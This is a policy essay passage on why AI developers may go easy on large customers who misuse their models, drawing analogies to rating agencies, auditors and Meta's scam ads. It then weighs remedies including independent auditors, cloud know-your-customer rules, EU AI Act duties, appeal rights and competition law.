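#### Hidden harm

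Rating agencies favoured their biggest clients more when the deals were hard to check. Efing and Hau estimate that extra business from an issuer made no difference to the rating of a deal with one tranche. When an issuer brought four times as much business, a deal with four tranches scored about 27% better, and a deal with ten tranches scored about 60% better.

AI developers share this condition, and theirs may be worse because their decisions are harder to check. Credit ratings are public, so anyone can later compare them with what happened to the loans, and Reynolds and Francis could do their study only because audit reports are public too. A developer that decides not to act against a coding tool publishes nothing about the decision, and it may not have kept the prompts either.

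#### Late discovery

The link between how much business a client gave a rating agency and how good its ratings were was nearly three times as strong for deals from 2004 to 2006 as for deals before the boom. While house prices rose, few borrowers defaulted, so a generous rating looked no worse than an honest one. Agencies collected their fees immediately, years before the losses came.

Some AI misuse comes to light much faster than the problems with the mortgage ratings did. A hospital knows within hours that ransomware has locked its computers, although it may never learn which model helped write it. Slow espionage or fraud is more like the mortgage ratings, since the victim may not notice for months.

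A boom made rating agencies more eager to please issuers because there were more fees to win. But an AI developer that is short of chips during a boom has less reason to please a large customer, because it can sell a suspended customer's computing capacity to someone else.

#### Somewhere else to go

Every issuer wanted a higher rating and could take a deal to another rating agency. Companies that received a going-concern warning from their auditor often left too, but according to research that Reynolds and Francis cite, they didn't get a better report from the next auditor. Threatening to leave is much less effective if competitors apply the same standard.

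AI customers can switch providers more easily than audit clients can, especially for routine work. A customer that wants to escape enforcement altogether can download an open model and run it privately. But while a rating agency's leniency benefited all its clients, an AI developer's leniency benefits mainly customers who break the rules. A bank that issued mortgage securities wanted an inflated rating, whereas a company that makes a coding tool gains almost nothing when one of its users writes ransomware. A customer that is reselling access or copying the model has interests much closer to the bank's.

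The Meta reports suggest that a company may be lenient with customers even when they don't threaten to leave. A consultancy hired by Meta found that TikTok was stricter with Chinese advertisers and that Google checked identities thoroughly, so scammers had few better places to go. Meta still had reason to tolerate them because they paid. An AI developer could likewise be lenient with a paying customer, even if that customer badly needs its model.

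#### Who pays for the harm

Auditors feared lawsuits that could destroy them, but rating agencies had less to fear at the time. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) notes that S&P and Moody's settled with the US government over inflated ratings only in 2015 and 2017, about a decade after the boom.

Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, while the scam ads it thought carried the most legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months. In a November 2024 document, it concluded that this revenue almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement. In the earlier inequality, p × H was well below R. According to the same document, Meta's leaders decided to act only when regulators were about to. Stone denied that this was the company's policy. But SiliconANGLE (2026), describing a later Reuters report, wrote that Meta had introduced identity checks for advertisers only where the law required them.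 Taiwanese officials said that scam ads fell significantly after Taiwan required the checks.

AI developers seem closer to Meta than to auditors in this respect. Investors who lost money on bad accounts knew who had signed the audit report, while a hospital that suffers an attack may not know which developer to sue. But courts have decided few cases of this kind, and a single AI disaster could cost a developer far more than Meta's expected fines. Andersen collapsed over a client that provided 0.6% of its revenue, which its partners presumably hadn't thought possible.

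## Contracts and laws that could make enforcement depend less on the developer

Reuters found that Meta checked advertisers' identities only where the law required it. Few laws put similar pressure on AI developers to police their customers. Several proposals would change who makes or checks enforcement decisions, but most of their supporters were concerned with dangerous models, foreign hackers or expensive cloud contracts, so some proposals suit this problem better than others.

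### Auditors with access to decisions about large accounts

In the earlier hospital example, the developer's expected cost from the misuse was $50 million, less than the $110 million it would lose by cutting off the customer. An auditor likely to report the case could raise the chance of exposure from 10% to 50% and the expected cost to $250 million, so the developer would then do better to cut the customer off.

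The closest thing to such an audit is a voluntary accord. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four commitments. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

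The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The White House also announced no way to enforce the accord, which President Trump called "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

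None of the four commitments, as Mascellino describes them, mentions customers. A determined auditor might still be able to examine them, because the internal team has to make sure that the company fixes the problems it identifies, and a coding tool that ignores reports of malware is arguably such a problem. But an auditor could also satisfy the accord by testing a developer's filters without reviewing any customer's file. Google is the only one of the three cloud companies reselling Claude that signed the accord.

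The accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) pointed out in *Schellman CEO*. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope that leaves out major risks. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) calls for rules that stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both writers are in the business of selling such assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules, but the rating agencies' generosity to their best clients supports their case.

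An audit of customer enforcement would have to look at large accounts separately. A random sample of 100 of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans from the first half of 2026 would have about a 0.2% chance of including one of its roughly 250 largest customers, even if Anthropic had banned all of them. Checking those 250 directly would cost $5 million, or about 0.015% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026, if each took 40 hours at $500 an hour. Both of those inputs are guesses. Developers would probably object more to letting outsiders read their internal discussions than to the cost. For customers with zero data retention, the auditor might have no prompts to read.

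A stricter system would stop developers from choosing their own inspectors. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing independent examiners inside AI companies, modelled on the federal oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. It cites the Pentagon's practice of stationing staff in contractors' factories to watch weapons being made. The framework is about how dangerous a model is, but the examiners could also ask why a large customer still had access after repeated warnings. Mandatory examiners would need legislation, and Duball reported in September that Trump still opposed a federal AI law and that Congress was deadlocked.

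### Fixed rules and published figures

In the 1980s, US regulators were too patient with insolvent savings banks and let many stay open. Congress responded in 1991 by requiring regulators to take specific steps whenever a bank's capital fell below set levels. The rule worked less well than its supporters had hoped, because when hundreds of banks failed after 2008, their reported capital had often fallen too late for those steps to prevent heavy losses.

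A developer could commit to a similar schedule for misuse. OpenAI's process for GPT-5, which includes a warning email and usually a seven-day limit, comes close, but outsiders can't tell whether it applies to large customers with custom contracts.

Choosing what triggers each step is the hard part. Suppose a filter wrongly flags one request in a million. A coding tool whose users send 200 million requests a month would collect about 200 false flags, while an equally honest startup with 500,000 requests would usually collect none. A limit of 100 flags would suspend the larger company even though it had done nothing wrong. A limit on the rate of flags would treat the two alike, but real criminals could go unnoticed in the larger company's traffic. It would probably be better to judge how the customer responds to flags, for instance whether it investigates each flagged account within three days.

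Developers could keep their discretion over enforcement but publish figures on it by customer size. US accounting rules require companies to disclose a very large customer's share of revenue, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Neither requires developers to disclose how often they suspend large and small customers.

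The enforcement figures should be easy to produce, but they could identify a customer. If a developer reported one suspension among its five largest customers, journalists would soon work out which one it was. Reporting on a group of 250 customers after a six-month delay would mostly avoid that. A developer could also improve its figures by deciding that awkward cases weren't breaches, so an auditor would need to see the cases it closed without action.

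### Cloud resellers as regulatory intermediaries

A cloud company knows who pays for its computers and can shut a customer out. Lennart Heim and colleagues argued that governments could therefore use cloud companies as regulatory intermediaries, which would secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers do and enforce rules against them. Their proposal mainly concerned training models. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) extends it to requests sent to finished models. Amazon, for example, could record who buys Claude through Bedrock, check that the buyer's business is genuine, and suspend the buyer on a regulator's order even if Anthropic preferred to wait.

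The US government proposed part of this in 2024. The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (KYC means "know your customer") would require US companies that rent out computing power to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records of their accounts. The companies would also have to report when foreign customers train large AI models, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explained in *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024). They would be responsible for making sure their foreign resellers made the same checks, as the law firm Akin noted in *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*.

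Even if Commerce adopted the rule as written, the rule would do little about the misuse of Claude or GPT. It leaves out American customers, and the AI reports it requires cover training a model, not using one. It applies only to services on which customers can run software "that is not predefined". An ordinary API may fall outside the rule, because someone who sends prompts to Claude is using a model that Anthropic has already built.

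The cost is also uncertain. Commerce believed that many providers and resellers already collected the necessary information. In *The long arm of US AI regulation reaches through the cloud*, the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin suspected that this was a "pious hope".

Identity checks are harder to apply to using a model than to training one. Ansari notes that companies training a model tend to be large and easy to identify, while requests to a finished model arrive in huge numbers, often from other software. A reseller could keep costs down by checking each account once. But if a coding tool company bought Claude through Amazon, the check would only identify the company, which Amazon already knows from billing, and not the programmer using the tool. Checks would be more useful against relays and networks of false accounts, where it's unclear who the buyer is.

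Resellers also profit from the traffic they would police. At a commission of 16 cents per dollar, a reseller would lose $88 million a year if a $550 million customer left, while Anthropic would lose $462 million. That suggests the reseller would be less tempted than Anthropic to ignore violations, but the customer may spend much more on the reseller's other services than on Claude. If a company spends $10 million a year on Claude through Amazon and $100 million on Amazon's other services, Amazon could lose more than Anthropic if the company left. Meta's large Chinese agencies also earned a commission, and much of the fraud there came through them.

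Banks have a similar conflict of interest, which the law tries to overcome with penalties. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to US money-laundering charges and agreed to pay about $3 billion, after holding down its compliance spending while its business and risks grew. Because cloud resellers, like developers, can profit from leniency, a duty on them would need penalties larger than that profit and inspectors to check their records.

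### Duties on companies that build on a model

The EU AI Act divides duties between developers and the companies that use their models. The developers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to Wang, and the EU is phasing in other parts of the Act.

| Company | Main duties under the AI Act | Effect on customer enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a general-purpose model | Document the model and inform companies that build on it | The coding tool company learns about the model, but the developer learns nothing about the tool's users |
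| Developer of a model with "systemic risk" | Also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attack | The developer may have to report an attack, but no set step against a customer follows |
| Company that substantially modifies a model | May take on a developer's duties for the modified model | Ordinary coding tools are unlikely to qualify |
| Company that uses a high-risk AI system | Assign human oversight, monitor the system and keep logs | Covers uses such as screening job applicants, but rarely the writing of software |

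The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under the European Commission's guidance, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties if the additional training uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. A coding tool that surrounds Claude with its own instructions and software does no training, so it falls below that threshold. Williams and colleagues reported that the EU's AI Office expected very few companies to take on a developer's duties by modifying a model.

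Developers can use a code of practice to help them comply with their duties, but the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes it as voluntary. The Act's duty to share information falls mainly on the developer, which must inform the companies that build on its model, so a developer that wants to know more about a coding tool's users has to rely on its contract with the tool's maker.

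Williams and colleagues would start with voluntary guidance and duties on developers, and add direct duties on the companies that modify their models only where necessary. Developers are few and well resourced, but they might respond to new duties by restricting everyone, and a regulator might be unable to step in directly if the developers' measures failed. The companies that modify models are numerous and varied, and regulation can weigh heavily on the small ones.

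Large coding tools seem a better case for direct legal duties. A law limited to tools with more than, say, 100,000 users would cover few companies, most of which could afford to comply. It would bind them even if the developer was afraid to complain.

In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026), OpenAI urged governments to require developers, companies that host models, companies that build on them, and users to secure the systems they control. Spreading these duties would suit OpenAI because others would share the blame when something went wrong, but it would also give duties to the companies that know who the users are.

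Such duties depend on the companies being honest. Ansari rated 20 technical measures for governing models in use and found that major providers already used the technology behind 15 of them. But the ratings assume that the company between the developer and the user cooperates, and none of the measures was adequate against a company with a state's resources. Wang proposes that companies keep a record of each consequential action an AI takes, including who approved it and what happened. The format would be the same for every developer's models, so investigators could follow a task across several of them. However, a company breaking the rules would control the evidence.

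### Notice, reasons and appeal

A customer that loses access unfairly has few rights beyond its contract. A 2019 EU regulation gave more protection to businesses that sell through online marketplaces and app stores. A platform that suspended a seller had to give reasons by the time the suspension began. It also had to give 30 days' notice before closing an account, unless the law required faster action or the seller had repeatedly broken the platform's terms. Larger platforms also had to run a complaints process.

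That regulation concerned platforms that connect businesses with consumers, so it didn't cover a developer selling API access. A version for AI would have to include cuts in supply, like Windsurf's, as well as closed accounts. Applying it to large customers needn't add much work, given how many appeals Anthropic already receives from small ones. It would need to limit the detail in the reasons developers give, since a detailed explanation could show a real offender how to avoid detection.

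Europe also has rules on switching between cloud companies. The Next Web reported that since September 2025, customers have been able to leave on two months' notice and move their data and other assets within 30 days. From January 2027, the old supplier can't charge them for the move.

Lawmakers wrote these rules to prevent lock-in, in which a customer stays with a supplier because leaving is too difficult or expensive. The rules therefore limit a supplier's ability to keep a customer, but they don't require it to serve one it no longer wants. A coding tool company that lost access to a model might be able to use them to retrieve its files, but not to regain access to the model. Nobody has yet ruled on whether the rules cover model APIs.

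### Competition law on refusing to supply

Competition law can sometimes force a company to supply a rival, but only if the company has great market power. In the United States, even a monopolist can usually choose its customers. One exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a ski company that had ended a joint ticket with a smaller competitor and refused to sell it tickets even at full price. In 2004, the Court described that case as at or near the limit of liability. A developer would resemble the ski company if it gave up profitable sales to the maker of a coding tool to help its own tool, but the maker would first have to prove that the developer had monopoly power.

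European courts have been more willing to intervene. In *Commercial Solvents*, in 1974, the EU's top court ruled against a chemical company that stopped selling a drug ingredient to a customer when it decided to make the drug itself. Critics fear that AI developers that sell their own coding tools will similarly cut off customers that compete with them. The 1998 *Bronner* ruling set a stricter test, requiring that the product be indispensable to the competitor and that the refusal be likely to eliminate competition. In a 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, the court relaxed the indispensability requirement for digital platforms that a dominant company had opened to others. The same reasoning might apply to a model API, which a developer creates for other companies to use. But the court also accepted that a company may refuse access to protect a platform's security, which could cover cutoffs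 for real misuse.

Cursor would have had trouble winning such a case against OpenAI, because it had several other suppliers and OpenAI's models were hardly indispensable to it. A small company that relied on one developer might have a better argument, but competition cases usually take years, and the company could go out of business before its case was decided.

### Where the remedies conflict

A duty to keep supplying customers could block a justified cutoff. If a developer suspected a customer of copying its model but couldn't yet prove it, a court might order the developer to keep supplying the customer until the case ended. By then the customer could have finished copying the model. OpenAI's change-of-control clause avoided this problem because OpenAI didn't have to prove a breach.

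The risk of a lawsuit would also make developers more cautious about cutting customers off. If the developer in the earlier example of a $550 million customer also saw a 20% chance of having to pay $200 million for a wrongful cutoff, its threshold would rise from $110 million to $150 million. The higher threshold would protect customers that had done nothing wrong, but it would also protect some that had broken the rules.

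The law could set different rules for cutting off customers for safety reasons and for commercial reasons. A developer that suspected serious misuse could suspend a customer immediately, but would have to show its evidence to an independent reviewer within ten days. A commercial cutoff might require 90 days' notice. Developers would then have a reason to describe commercial decisions as safety measures, so the reviewer would need the power to restore access and award compensation, though ten days without its main model could still ruin a small company.

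Record-keeping duties conflict with privacy. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests intrudes on users far more than monitoring a training run. If every coding tool company and cloud reseller had to store prompts for a year, investigators could reconstruct more attacks, but thieves would also have several more copies of law firms' and hospitals' secrets to steal. A lighter rule would require the coding tool company to record which user sent each request, but not the text, and to hand over a name only when there was good evidence of misuse. Investigators would still miss some slow attacks under this rule.
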